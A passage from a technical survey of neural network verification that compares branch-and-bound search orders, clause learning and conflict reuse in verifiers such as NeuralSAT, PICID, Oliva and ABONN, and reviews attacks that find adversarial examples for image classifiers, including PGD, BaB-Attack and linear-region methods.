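On 60 hard image problems, all of them safe, restarts increased the number of NeuralSAT's proofs from 38 to 58. NeuralSAT learned clauses both with and without restarts, so this result doesn't measure the effect of clause learning by itself. α,β-CROWN, which had no clause learning, proved all 60. Across all the benchmarks in the study, NeuralSAT found 136 attacks and α,β-CROWN found 133, but NeuralSAT runs two ordinary attacks before its search starts, so learned clauses may not explain the difference.

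In a network with 62,464 neurons, the average learned clause involved 16 of them. Duong and colleagues point out that such a clause can block 2^62448 activation patterns. That is only one in 65,536 of all the patterns.

BICCOS has to compute a new bound to shorten a cut, whereas PICID gets a short clause directly from the proof. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) connects a SAT solver to Marabou, which proves a subproblem safe by adding up linear constraints until they contradict each other. The clause includes only the splits that appear in that sum or in the proofs of the limits it uses. In the two-neuron example, the sum can consist of y₁ ≤ 2 and y₂ = 0. The limit y₁ ≤ 2 holds without any split, so the clause involves only the second neuron.

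PICID was 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou on problems with no attack, and 0.66 to 2.9 times as fast on problems with one. It found more attacks than Marabou on a sentence benchmark (620 against 578) but fewer on handwritten digits (25 against 36), where it completed more proofs (209 against 165). PICID also changes how Marabou chooses splits, so these differences can't all come from clause learning.

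Either kind of cut may still contain conditions that follow from its other conditions. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) removes them with a graph that records which ReLU states imply which others. If "neuron 1 on" implies "neuron 2 on", a cut that contains both can drop the second.

Learned clauses don't prevent the exponential worst case. In the network made of m copies of the two-neuron example, there are 3^m activation patterns where each copy has only its first neuron on, only its second, or both. Any region containing two of these patterns leaves at least one copy unresolved, so its linear bound is negative and the search can't prune it. Each pruned region therefore covers at most one of the patterns, and the verifier needs 3^m regions no matter how much it shortens the clauses, unless the clauses also tighten its bounds.

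### Carrying conflicts to the next query

Verifiers often answer a series of similar questions, for example when they narrow down the distance to the nearest attack by testing different radii. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, show that a conflict from one query is guaranteed to hold in another under three conditions:

- The network is the same.
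- The new perturbation set lies inside the old one.
- Every output that counts as an attack in the new query also did in the old one.

If the new query had an attack with the forbidden combination, the same input would also be an attack in the old query, where the search had already ruled it out.

In the two-neuron example, the box has radius 1 and the conflict is "second neuron off". The conflict still holds if the radius shrinks to 0.8. It doesn't hold at radius 1.3, because the point (1.28, 1.3) has the second neuron off and a margin of −0.08. It does hold at radius 1.2, but the old proof doesn't cover the larger box, so the verifier has to check it again. The conflict also fails if we keep radius 1 but count any margin below 0.6 as an attack, since (0.98, 1) has the second neuron off and a margin of 0.52.

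By the same rule, conflicts from a max-norm box apply to a Euclidean ball with the same centre and radius, because the ball lies inside the box. Conflicts from a search for any misclassification also apply to a search for a particular rival class, but conflicts found for one rival class don't carry over to another. If the network is retrained, the verifier has to discard all its stored conflicts.

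When a verifier searches over radii, it can therefore reuse conflicts only from queries at larger radii. If it tests 1, then 0.5, then 0.75, the third query can use conflicts from the first but not from the second. The first query's conflicts remain valid even though it ended with an attack, because the regions it had already pruned are still safe.

Elsaleh and colleagues added this method to Marabou. At each subproblem, after ordinary bound propagation, a SAT solver checks the current ReLU states against the stored conflicts. This check may prune the subproblem or fix the states of more neurons. The table gives per-task averages for two uses of the method.

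| Task | Time without reuse | With reuse | Conflicts stored | Times they had an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius, digits | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Input splitting, spacecraft controller | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 7.9 | 1.7 |

Reuse also let the verifier determine the radius for 185 of 1,000 digits, up from 160 without it. The spacecraft figures leave out 189 queries that needed no input split, since reuse could not have helped with those.

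In a third test, the verifier searched for a small set of pixels enough to guarantee a traffic-sign classifier's answer. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced reusable conflicts, and for those images, reusing them reduced the average set from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels. For about the first 20 seconds, the version with reuse was sometimes slightly behind because it was still recording conflicts. This implementation stores every split on the path to a pruned subproblem, so shortening the conflicts might make them useful more often.

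*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) instead saves the splits and reuses them in later queries. Because splits only divide the problem, reusing them is safe even when the perturbation set grows, but the verifier has to bound every part again.

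## Which remaining region to search first

The basic branch-and-bound loop reaches the same verdict in whatever order it takes open subproblems, but a good order can find an attack much sooner. The search can stop at the first adversarial example, but Xu and colleagues point out that a proof has to cover every leaf of the search tree (every region that the search does not split further).

Suppose the search has divided the perturbation set into n regions, and a quick test would reveal an attack in k of them. Testing the regions in random order finds the first attack after an average of

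(n + 1)/(k + 1)

tests. With 999 regions and attacks in nine of them, that is 100 tests. The best order needs one test and the worst needs 991. If no region contains an attack, every order needs 999.

The same is true when the search creates its regions as it goes. On a safe network, it splits a subproblem whenever the bound is not positive, so every order builds the same tree. This assumes that the bounds and splits depend only on the subproblem. Learned clauses and cuts break this assumption, because the order determines which are available in later branches.

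The order in which regions are visited can also affect how long a proof takes, because it can change which neurons the verifier splits. In *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the order of visits but kept the rule for choosing neurons. They were surprised that their verifier also completed proofs faster on one CIFAR-10 network. They think the rule produced better splits under the new order.

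Bunel and colleagues note that search order also matters more when the task is to find the lowest margin, because finding a low value early lets the search prune more regions.

### Breadth-first, depth-first and worst-bound-first

Breadth-first search takes the oldest open subproblem, so it finishes each level of the tree before starting the next. If it can't prune anything, it has to bound 1,023 subproblems before it reaches one ten splits deep.

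Depth-first search takes the newest subproblem and reaches the same depth after computing at most 21 bounds, two for each split and one for the whole box. Bounds are usually tighter in small regions, so their minimisers are more likely to be real attacks. Depth-first search also needs little memory, since it leaves only one open subproblem per level. However, if it enters a large safe branch early, it has to close that whole branch before searching elsewhere.

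Worst-bound-first search takes the subproblem with the lowest bound. Optimisation researchers call this "best-first", and *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models* (2026) chose it over the other two orders for speed. The bound for the whole perturbation set is the lowest bound among the open subproblems, so only work on the subproblem with that bound can raise it. This order therefore helps when minimising a function, or when time runs out and the user wants the best bound so far. It doesn't shorten a proof of safety, because every bound must become positive whatever the order.

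Verifiers differ in how they choose the next region. Reluplex, Planet and several other early tools didn't rank their subproblems, according to Bunel and colleagues. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), an earlier version of their work, already searched the subproblem with the lowest bound first. The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues describes a stack for input splitting, so the verifier searches the newest regions first.

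On a graphics processor, the verifier chooses a batch of regions instead of a single one. A batch of 10,000 can hold all 8,192 regions at a depth of thirteen splits, so breadth-first search needs only one round per level down to that depth. In larger trees, the verifier must still choose which regions to include. *GEAR* (2026), a general optimisation solver that uses CROWN bounds, fills each batch with the lowest-bound regions. *PaNGEA* (2026), another optimisation solver, fills half of each batch with the lowest-bound regions and half with the highest-bound, to balance raising the overall bound against finding good solutions.

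### Does a lower bound make an attack likelier?

Oliva, which Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, introduced, assumes that a region with a more negative bound is more likely to contain an attack. But the bound combines two things:

bound = lowest real margin − approximation error.

Ranking regions by their bounds ranks them by their real margins only if the errors are similar.

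Here is a case where they are not. Suppose a network has two rival classes, A and B. The margin against A is three copies of the two-neuron network, or 6.1 minus the six ReLU outputs. It never falls below 0.1, but its linear bound is −2.9. The margin against B is −0.1 + ReLU(x) − 0.5x, where x is a separate input between −1 and 1. With a lower slope of 0 or 1, its linear bound is −0.6 and the minimiser is not an attack. There is an attack at x = 0, however, and a single split at 0 reveals it.

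Worst-bound-first search starts with rival A, where the approximation error is 3.0, compared with 0.5 for rival B. Every subproblem it cannot prune in A's region has a bound of −0.9 or lower, so it examines all 53 of A's subproblems before it splits B's region. If it had started with B, it would have found the attack after computing three bounds, one for each rival and one for half of B's region.

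Zhang, Bandara and colleagues justify their premise by assuming that if one set of real outputs contains another, the verifier's approximation of the first also contains its approximation of the second. Linear bounds don't always satisfy this assumption. The two-neuron network with constant 2.5 has outputs from 0.5 to 2.5 and a lower bound of −0.5. The linear function 1.5 + 1.1x, for x between −1 and 1, has a wider range, from 0.4 to 2.6, but its lower bound is exactly 0.4.

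The premise is more plausible for regions with similar networks and similar splits, and for regions deep in the tree, where the search has removed much of the approximation error. A bound of −0.5 after 20 splits is therefore better evidence of an attack than the same bound after two.

### Oliva's score and its two searches

Oliva ranks subproblems in what its designers call the counterexample potentiality order. The ranking uses a score, which they call suspiciousness, that combines depth and bound:

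score = λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/p_min.

Here depth is the number of splits so far, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, p is the region's bound and p_min is the lowest bound. The weight λ is 0.5 by default. A region with a positive bound scores minus infinity, and a region whose minimiser is a real attack scores plus infinity.

The greedy version starts at the top of the tree and repeatedly moves to the half with the higher score until it reaches an unsplit region. It splits that region, bounds both halves and passes the higher score back up the path, so that each branch stores the highest score below it.

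A greedy search can spend a long time in the wrong branch if the score is misleading. The second version therefore adds randomness, using an idea from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes many random moves early on and fewer later. At each step down the tree, it computes

q = exp(−(difference between the two scores)/T).

With probability q, the search picks one of the two halves at random, and otherwise it takes the one with the higher score. The probability q falls as the temperature T falls, and T starts at 1 and drops by 1% per iteration. If the scores differ by 0.1, the search takes the lower-scoring half 45% of the time at the start, 38% after 100 iterations and 6.5% after 300.

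Zhang, Bandara and colleagues tested both versions of Oliva on 690 robustness problems, 178 on two networks for MNIST digits and 512 on three CIFAR-10 networks. They chose the radii so that a breadth-first verifier had to split at least once. Oliva used the same bounds and the same rule for choosing neurons as that verifier, so the comparison isolates the effect of search order fairly well. Within 1,000 seconds per problem, breadth-first search solved 276 problems, the greedy version 539 and the annealing version 510. Almost all of the greedy version's gain came from CIFAR-10, where it solved 377 problems and breadth-first search solved 115. On MNIST, the greedy version solved 162 and breadth-first search 161.

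α,β-CROWN solved 307 of the 690 problems and NeuralSAT 343, but this says little about search order. The tools use different bounds, and the tests ran on an eight-core processor, although α,β-CROWN gets much of its speed from a graphics processor.

The study's headline speed-ups over breadth-first search are 25 times on MNIST and 80 times on CIFAR-10, but those are maximums. The median over all networks was about 2.2 for both versions, and in the worst case the greedy version took 50 times as long as breadth-first search. The conference version, *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of BaB Trees* (2025), also gives mean speed-ups separately for problems with an attack and problems proved safe:

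| Network | Attack found, greedy | Attack found, annealing | Proved safe, greedy | Proved safe, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 4.29 | 5.99 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 1.31 | 1.54 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 3.07 | 5.32 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 2.86 | 4.05 | 1.38 | 1.46 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 1.36 | 1.96 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

As expected, the gains are larger where an attack exists. The attack figures cover only problems that breadth-first search also solved, so they leave out the cases where search order helped most. Proofs ranged from 16% slower to 50% faster, though their times should not have changed if the splits were independent of the order.

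It is less clear that the score caused the speed-up. On 25 problems from the Wide network, the mean speed-up was 3.39 with the bound alone (λ = 0, or worst-bound-first), 4.13 with depth alone (λ = 1) and 4.69 with equal weights. Depth alone, which amounts to depth-first search with random tie-breaking, did better than worst-bound-first.

The Wide network has 6,244 ReLUs, so under the formula, with equal weights (λ = 0.5) and a lowest bound of −2, being 15 splits deeper makes up for a difference of only 0.005 in the bound. The search orders for λ = 0 and λ = 0.5 should therefore be almost the same, yet their speed-ups differ by more than those for λ = 0 and λ = 1. Near-ties or chance may explain much of the variation in speed-up.

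The results for different cooling rates suggest the same thing. On the Wide network, the annealing version did best when T fell by only 0.1% per iteration, which keeps its choices fairly random for hundreds of iterations. At that rate, it was on average 1.07 times as fast as the greedy version. Part of Oliva's gain may come simply from reaching deep regions sooner than breadth-first search does.

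### Monte Carlo tree search

Fukuda and colleagues' verifier, ABONN, came before Oliva and uses the same score. It chooses between two halves with a rule from Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. The rule adds a bonus for branches that the search has neglected:

score + c · √(2 ln N / n).

N is the number of subproblems in the current branch, n is the number in the half under consideration, and c is 0.2 by default. Suppose one half has a score of 0.40 and contains 91 subproblems, while the other has a score of 0.25 and contains 7. The bonus raises their values to 0.46 and 0.48, so ABONN chooses the half with fewer subproblems. Game programs usually estimate a position's value from random play, but ABONN uses the score and makes no random choices.

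ABONN solved 397 of 552 problems, and a breadth-first verifier solved 230. As with Oliva, the gain came entirely from CIFAR-10, where ABONN solved 248 problems and the breadth-first verifier solved 76. On MNIST, ABONN solved slightly fewer, 149 against 154. Turning the bonus off by setting c = 0 gave the best result in one of the three tuning tests, and c = 0.2 was best in the other two.

ABONN follows a fixed policy, so if its score and bonus lead it away from an attack, running it again repeats the same search. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues compared it with Oliva's annealing version on 34 problems that have attacks. On many of those that took more than 300 seconds, ABONN found no attack but repeated runs of Oliva did. On one problem, ABONN failed even with extra time. However, the comparison gives Oliva an advantage, because several runs with different random seeds also use several times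 the computation.

### Cheap attacks before and during the search

The simplest way to find an attack early is to look for one before building a tree. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN usually works in three stages. It runs PGD from many starting points, then computes one bound for the whole region, and starts branch and bound only if PGD finds no attack and the bound doesn't prove the region safe. The tree search also takes its starting limits on the neurons from the second stage's bounds.

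MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the documentation for MATLAB's interface to the verifier, lists a default of 100 PGD steps and 64 random restarts. In its example, the verifier checks 20 images of digits with PGD and a CROWN bound but no branch and bound. PGD finds adversarial examples for 13 images, the bound proves four safe, and only three remain undecided.

Whether to attack or bound first depends on how often each succeeds and how long it takes. If the attack takes time A and breaks a share s of the problems, while the bound takes time B and proves a share p safe, then attacking first is faster on average when

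s/A > p/B.

At the success rates in the MATLAB example, attacking first is better unless it takes more than 3.25 times as long as bounding. MathWorks' sample configuration for ACAS Xu, where most properties hold, instead runs PGD after computing the first bounds.

Verifiers can also look for adversarial examples during the tree search. Planet had no such step and could return one only after fixing every ReLU. *A Unified View* tested random points in each region, and many verifiers test the minimiser of the bound. α,β-CROWN can also run PGD within individual subproblems, since an attack may be easier to find in a smaller region. For input splitting, the ACAS Xu configuration delays these attacks until 80 seconds have passed. The default delay of 10⁸ seconds, about three years, effectively turns them off.

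Running a PGD attack first also removes the problems with easy attacks, so the search order can help only on the rest. Oliva's published algorithm starts with a bound instead, and the selection of its test problems didn't exclude those PGD could break. Its results therefore don't show that it finds attacks PGD would miss. BaB-Attack, covered in the next section, targets those attacks and uses beam search and diving to choose its regions.

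### An early attack guided by bounds

Before these tree searches existed, *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used bounds to choose where PGD starts. This interval attack is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how bounds can guide an attack when the gradient does not.

The method encloses the network's output between two parallel linear functions over a small region around the current point. It uses their slope, the "interval gradient", in place of the ordinary gradient. In each iteration, it works as follows:

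1. Enlarge the region until the verifier can no longer prove it safe, or until its radius reaches about half of ε.
2. Move the current point along the interval gradient, staying inside the perturbation set.
3. Stop if the new point is an adversarial example.

After a fixed number of iterations, the method runs PGD from the point it has reached. A small region gives little more information than the ordinary gradient, while a large one makes the bounds too loose.

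In the one-input network with weight 4, PGD succeeds only from starts above 0.5, because the ReLU is off below 0.5. A region of radius 0.5 around x = 0.2 includes points where the ReLU is on, and its interval gradient points right, towards the attack at x = 1. With regions of that size, every start above 0.125 moves right, so the share of random starts that succeed rises from 25% to 44%.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 1,024 digit images and three networks trained to resist PGD, with ε = 0.3. They compared it with PGD and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, another gradient method:

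| Network | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Interval attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 39.2% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Five hidden layers | 34.4% | 32.2% | 44.4% |
| Convolutional | 7.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% |

All three attacks had the same amount of time on the first two networks. The paper reports an average relative gain of 47% over PGD, but the success rates give about 45%. The figures differ because the paper's 38% for the five-layer network is the gain over Carlini–Wagner. The gain over PGD on that network is 29%.

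The researchers also repeated Mądry and colleagues' test with 100,000 random starts, using two images that only the interval attack had broken. PGD again produced tightly clustered losses and found no adversarial example, while the interval attack succeeded from more than 50,000 of the starts. Tightly clustered PGD losses therefore don't guarantee that an image is safe. The two images were chosen because PGD had failed on them, so the test doesn't measure how common such cases are.

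The interval attack keeps no search tree, so it can return to areas that it has already proved safe.

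## BaB-Attack and the examples that gradient attacks miss

The interval attack used a verifier's bounds only to choose where PGD starts. BaB-Attack, which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2022, uses the verifier's whole tree search as an attack. It still splits on ReLUs and bounds each region, but it prioritizes the regions most likely to contain an adversarial example instead of trying to prove every region safe. It is meant for hard instances, where PGD and AutoAttack have found no adversarial example and the verifier has not proved that none exists.

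### Searching activation patterns instead of inputs

BaB-Attack chooses an activation pattern first and then solves for an input, whereas PGD searches over inputs, each of which determines its own pattern. Once BaB-Attack has fixed every ReLU, it can find the lowest margin for that pattern with the same linear program as the basic loop.

Zhang and colleagues call such a fully fixed pattern a leaf of the search tree. Every adversarial example lies at a leaf, and a single run of the network shows which one, since we only have to note which neurons have a positive input. Finding the right leaf without knowing the example is the hard part. (An attack that a verifier finds early, by testing a bound's minimiser, belongs to a leaf too, but the search doesn't have to go down to it.)

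The advantage of searching patterns is that a small region of the input space counts as much as a large one. Here is an artificial network where this matters. It has ten inputs between −1 and 1, and its margin is

f = 14.5 + the sum over all ten inputs of [0.5x_j − 20·ReLU(x_j − 0.9)].

Each bracket has two low points: −0.5 at x_j = −1, where its ReLU is off, and −1.5 at x_j = 1, where it is on. With k of the ten ReLUs on, the lowest margin is therefore 9.5 − k, and an attack needs all ten on. PGD with small steps succeeds only if every coordinate starts above 0.9, which happens about once in ten trillion random starts. But there are only 1,024 activation patterns, so a search could solve a linear program for each of them and be certain to find the attack. (A verifier would be quicker still, because the linear bound over the whole box has its minimum exactly at the attack.)

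Real networks have far too many activation patterns to check them all. The six networks that matter in the BaB-Attack experiments have between about 1,300 and 6,200 ReLUs each, so the search has to choose which patterns to check.

### Beam search from the top of the tree

According to Zhang and colleagues, verifiers that split the region with the worst bound first usually build a wide, shallow tree, which suits a proof but rarely gets near a leaf. BaB-Attack uses beam search, which keeps a limited number of regions at each stage and drops the others. One round works as follows:

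1. Split each region kept from the last round on D more neurons, which turns it into 2^D smaller regions. The first round starts from the whole perturbation set.
2. Bound all the new regions in one batch on a graphics processor, using α,β-CROWN.
3. Draw K of them at random to keep, with better odds for lower bounds.

In the experiments D was 8, so the first round bounded 256 regions and each later round up to 256 × K. The researchers set K as high as the processor's memory allowed. They also tuned the verifier's α and β values for 100 steps, because tighter bounds should guide the search better.

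If LB_i is the lower bound for region i, the chance of drawing it is

p_i = exp(−T · LB_i) / (the sum of exp(−T · LB_j) over all regions with LB_j < 0)

when LB_i is negative, and zero otherwise. The search therefore never spends time on a region already proved safe. The draws are without replacement. The table shows the chances on the first draw for four regions and two values of T.

| Lower bound | Chance with T = 0.1 | Chance with T = 1 |
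|---|---|---|
| −6 | 44% | 97.6% |
| −2 | 29% | 1.8% |
| −1 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues call T a temperature, but a higher T makes the choice greedier, which is the opposite of how temperature works in Oliva's annealing search. With their default of 0.1, a region's bound has to be 6.9 lower than another's to make it twice as likely to be drawn. If the bounds differ by only one or two, the formula excludes the safe regions and picks almost evenly among the rest. That may be sensible, because a very negative bound can come from a large approximation error instead of an attack.

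At eight splits per round, a network with 2,000 unstable neurons would need 250 rounds to reach a leaf. BaB-Attack passes some of the kept regions to a general-purpose MIP solver before the search gets that far. It uses the same encoding as MIPVerify, but the ReLU states set by the beam search are already filled in, so each MIP has fewer binary variables than the full problem. The time limit for each MIP is 30 seconds on the smallest network, 180 on the larger digit network and 360 on the CIFAR-10 networks, and up to eight run at once.

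### Using near misses

BaB-Attack keeps a pool of near misses, which are inputs inside the perturbation set with a small but positive margin. It does this because a MIP solver working alone cannot use the results of attacks that take less compute. BaB-Attack first fills the pool using a version of PGD that produces varied results, then adds inputs from the verifier's own attempts to find attacks and from the small MIPs. The pool keeps the M inputs with the lowest margins, and no two may have the same activation pattern.

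For each neuron, the search measures how far the pool agrees. If the neuron is on in n_i of the M near misses, the agreement is

c_i = |n_i − M/2| / M + 0.5,

which is simply the share of the pool in the more common state. A neuron that is on in nine of ten near misses has an agreement of 0.9, and so does one that is on in just one of them.

Diving uses this agreement to skip levels of the tree. Before the solver starts on a region from the beam search, BaB-Attack also fixes every neuron whose agreement is at least a threshold C. It sets each of these neurons to its common state, guessing that a real attack shares the states that the near misses share. MIP solvers have long used diving to find good solutions quickly, but a generic solver has no near misses from PGD to base its guesses on.

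The second use of the pool is large neighbourhood search, which works from the bottom of the tree upwards. It runs on the CPU while the beam search runs on the GPU. It takes a near miss, which already lies at a leaf, and frees the neurons whose states differ across the pool, defined as those where 1 − c_i reaches a second threshold. All other neurons keep their states, and the MIP solver looks for the lowest margin that the freed neurons allow. If the result is still not an attack, it goes into the pool and can help the next attempt. The researchers also tried running PGD again from the near misses, but this didn't help because PGD or something stronger had already optimised them.

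In the ten-input network, the solver can find an attack that PGD cannot. Suppose the pool holds two near misses, one with neurons 1 to 5 on and the other with neurons 6 to 10 on. Both have a margin of 4.5, and small steps can't improve either. They disagree on all ten neurons, so the search frees all ten and the solver finds the attack by combining the two. But neighbourhood search depends on the pool being varied enough. If neuron 10 is off in both near misses, the search keeps it off, and the lowest margin it can reach is 0.5.

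In the experiments, the first threshold was 1.0 and the second was 0. The 0 presumably means that any disagreement frees a neuron, since read literally it would free every neuron and bring back the full MIP. On that reading, diving and neighbourhood search fix the same neurons, those on which the whole pool agrees. Neighbourhood search therefore gives the solver the same problem whichever near miss it starts from. With the same pool, a dive searches only part of that neighbourhood, unless one of the beam search's splits contradicts the pool. Without such a contradiction, the dive's only advantage is that its problem is smaller, so the solver is more likely to finish in time.

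### What the search gives up

A complete verifier must either prove each region safe or keep it for later, but beam search discards the regions it doesn't select. With K at 40, for example, the third round would bound 10,240 regions at a depth where the full tree has 16.8 million. Some of the others lie inside regions already proved safe, but the search drops the rest without proof. Diving also drops a region without proof when it fixes a neuron in one state and never tries the other.

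When BaB-Attack finds no adversarial example, this does not prove that the whole perturbation set is safe, and the same is true of PGD. BaB-Attack's positive bounds are still valid, but they cover only the regions it examined.

Zhang and colleagues point out that beam search can be made complete by backtracking to the regions it dropped. In the worst case, the search would then visit every leaf, which they judged infeasible in time and memory for networks of this size. They instead aimed to find attacks as fast as possible.

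### How many hard instances it broke

The comparison covers six of the study's eight networks, with all 10,000 test images for each, and leaves out the two that had almost no hard instances. A and B classify MNIST digits, and C to F classify CIFAR-10 photographs. (The main text describes all six as trained against attacks, but the appendix lists F as ordinarily trained.)

The researchers compared BaB-Attack mainly with the "MIP attack", which gives Gurobi the whole problem at once. Each attack had one hour per image and eight CPU cores, and BaB-Attack also had a GPU. The researchers gave Gurobi the tight neuron bounds from α-CROWN, which made their MIP attack much stronger than the original version by Tjeng and colleagues.

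| Network | Hard instances | Broken by MIP attack | Broken by BaB-Attack | Mean time, MIP attack | Mean time, BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | 20 | 20 | 66 s | 36 s |
| B | 616 | 20 | 32 | 2,210 s | 167 s |
| C | 151 | 3 | 3 | 989 s | 55 s |
| D | 265 | 1 | 1 | 867 s | 96 s |
| E | 914 | 3 | 6 | 1,852 s | 108 s |
| F | 1,207 | 9 | 26 | 938 s | 66 s |
| Total | 3,200 | 56 | 88 | | |

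BaB-Attack broke 88 of the 3,200 hard instances, compared with 56 for the MIP attack, and at least matched the MIP attack on every network. The other 3,112 instances remained undecided. BaB-Attack's success rate was 43% on A, the smallest network, and about 5% or less on all the others. Nearly all of its gain over the MIP attack came from networks B and F.

BaB-Attack lowered measured robustness only slightly. On F, the upper limit on robust accuracy fell from 21.07% to 20.81%. Attacks that need less compute had already broken 13,430 images across the six networks, and BaB-Attack increased that total by less than 1%. All these counts date from 2022, and verifiers have since improved.

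The mean times exclude every run that reached the time limit, which makes both methods look faster than they are. By the table's averages, BaB-Attack's 88 successes took about 2.4 hours in total. If each of the 3,112 failures had used its full hour, they would have taken 130 days. The two attacks' averages also cover different images, so the apparent speed-ups of 9 to 18 times on B to F are only a rough guide. On A, many runs of both attacks finished in about ten seconds, most of which was start-up time.

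Zhang and colleagues tried six more attacks that search the input space. The strongest was Square, which changes random square patches and uses no gradient. It broke seven hard instances, four on A and three on B. An attack that models the distribution of adversarial examples broke two, as did a setting of AutoAttack that uses more compute. The other three attacks broke none.

This is good evidence that BaB-Attack finds examples that standard attacks miss, but the comparison is uneven. Every image had already survived AutoAttack, which includes lighter versions of Square and of one of the attacks that found nothing. None of the six attacks averaged more than 12 seconds per image, so the test doesn't show what Square would find in an hour.

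On images that no attack broke, BaB-Attack still reached lower margins than PGD and AutoAttack on all four networks that the researchers plotted. It seems to minimise the margin better, although an input with a positive margin is not an adversarial example.

### Which parts found the attacks

The researchers switched the parts on one at a time for networks A and B to see what each part contributes. They tested A on only 20 images, apparently the ones known to be breakable, and B on all 616 hard instances.

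| Version | Broken on A, of 20 | Broken on B, of 616 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search with random choices | 8 | 4 |
| Beam search guided by bounds | 16 | 6 |
| Guided, with diving | 16 | 10 |
| Guided, with neighbourhood search | 20 | 31 |
| Guided, with both | 20 | 32 |

Most of the gain on B came from neighbourhood search, which raised the count from 6 to 31. Diving added four attacks there without neighbourhood search but only one with it, as we would expect if a dive mostly searches part of the same neighbourhood.

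The verifier's bounds doubled the count on A, from 8 to 16, but on B they added only two attacks out of 616, which could easily be chance. The table has no row for neighbourhood search without the guided beam search, so we can't tell how many of the 31 attacks on B needed the bounds. The beam search also adds to the pool, so it may help indirectly. Still, on the harder of the two networks, the clearest gain came from using a MIP solver to recombine PGD's near misses, and the evidence that proving regions safe leads to more attacks is much weaker.

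Zhang and colleagues recommend running BaB-Attack last, after faster attacks have dealt with the easy images. It needs access to all the network's weights, and they designed it for networks that a verifier can handle, not large vision models.

### Attacks on one linear region at a time

Several other attacks search linear regions, each of which contains all the inputs with one activation pattern. The simplest, from *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016), searches only the region containing the original input for the nearest input with a different label, usually the label with the second-highest score. This search is fast because the region is convex, but it misses adversarial examples in every other region.

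BaB-Attack's closest forerunner is the method in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018). It looks for the nearest adversarial example, starting from one that a fast attack has found. It then picks a random point nearby, uses the point's activation pattern to identify the linear region containing it, and solves a convex problem for the closest adversarial example in that region. It repeats this for up to about 1,500 regions, alternating between a wide search and a narrow one around the best example so far.

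Croce and Hein explain that moving to a neighboring region instead of picking random points fails because the best point in a region usually lies where many ReLUs switch at once, and the number of regions that meet there grows exponentially. Random points, however, mostly land in large regions. An attack region like the one in the ten-input network would be as hard for this method to hit as for a random restart of PGD, unless the search already had an example close to it.

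On two tiny digit classifiers, with 50 and 65 hidden neurons, the method matched the exact answer from a MIP solver on all 50 test images. The Carlini–Wagner attack's examples were 3% and 7% farther away on average, and about 45% farther in the worst cases. Given extra time for seven successive runs, each starting from the previous result, the method found a closer example on 24 of 79 images where Carlini–Wagner had been clearly better.

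Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, moved the computation to a graphics processor and attacked networks with more than 2.5 million neurons. The new version records the activation patterns it has visited so that it never solves the same region twice. While solving a region, it computes a rising lower bound on the distance to any adversarial example there, and it prunes the region once the bound exceeds the best distance found so far. Each bound covers only one linear region, so the method can't rule out thousands of regions at once, as branch and bound can.

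The next table shows the share of 500 test digits that each attack left correctly classified when the Euclidean size of the change was limited. A lower share is better for the attacker.

| Network and limit | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Carlini–Wagner | Linear-region attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against max-norm attacks, 1.5 | 74.8% | 77.6% | 25.8% |
| Trained against max-norm attacks, 2.0 | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% |
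| Trained against Euclidean attacks, 2.0 | 67.2% | 70.6% | 68.0% |
| Trained against Euclidean attacks, 2.5 | 36.6% | 46.4% | 41.6% |

PGD made the first network look fairly robust when it was almost defenceless. On the second, PGD with many restarts was slightly better than the linear-region attack, and on CIFAR-10 Carlini–Wagner was slightly better on average. The large gap appeared where the network had been trained against one kind of change and attacked with another. Croce and colleagues recommend their attack mainly because it was at most 5 percentage points behind the best attack in any test, while each of the others was far behind in at least one.

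Neither method tracks which regions remain, so neither can determine when to stop. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) presents a method that moves systematically from one linear region to the next and solves the attack exactly in each. This guarantees the best attack within the limits, but only after visiting every region.

A more recent method gives up that guarantee and moves only where the margin improves. Tong, Cai and Serra (2024), in *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks*, solve a linear program in the current region, step slightly past the solution in the same direction and continue from the region they land in. When the margin stops improving, they find a new starting point by solving a relaxed version of the whole network and forcing randomly chosen neurons, one after another, into the opposite of their last state. Like diving, this fixes ReLUs to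 reach a new part of the tree, but it does so to vary the starting points, whereas diving is guided by what the near misses have in common.

Tong and colleagues tested the method on 50 images of digits and a classifier with 1,000 hidden neurons, limiting the sum of all pixel changes to 5. With an hour per image, it found an adversarial example in 10% of cases where Gurobi found none. It reached a better value than Gurobi in 68% of cases and a worse one in 30%. The comparison included no gradient attack, so these images may not have been hard for PGD.

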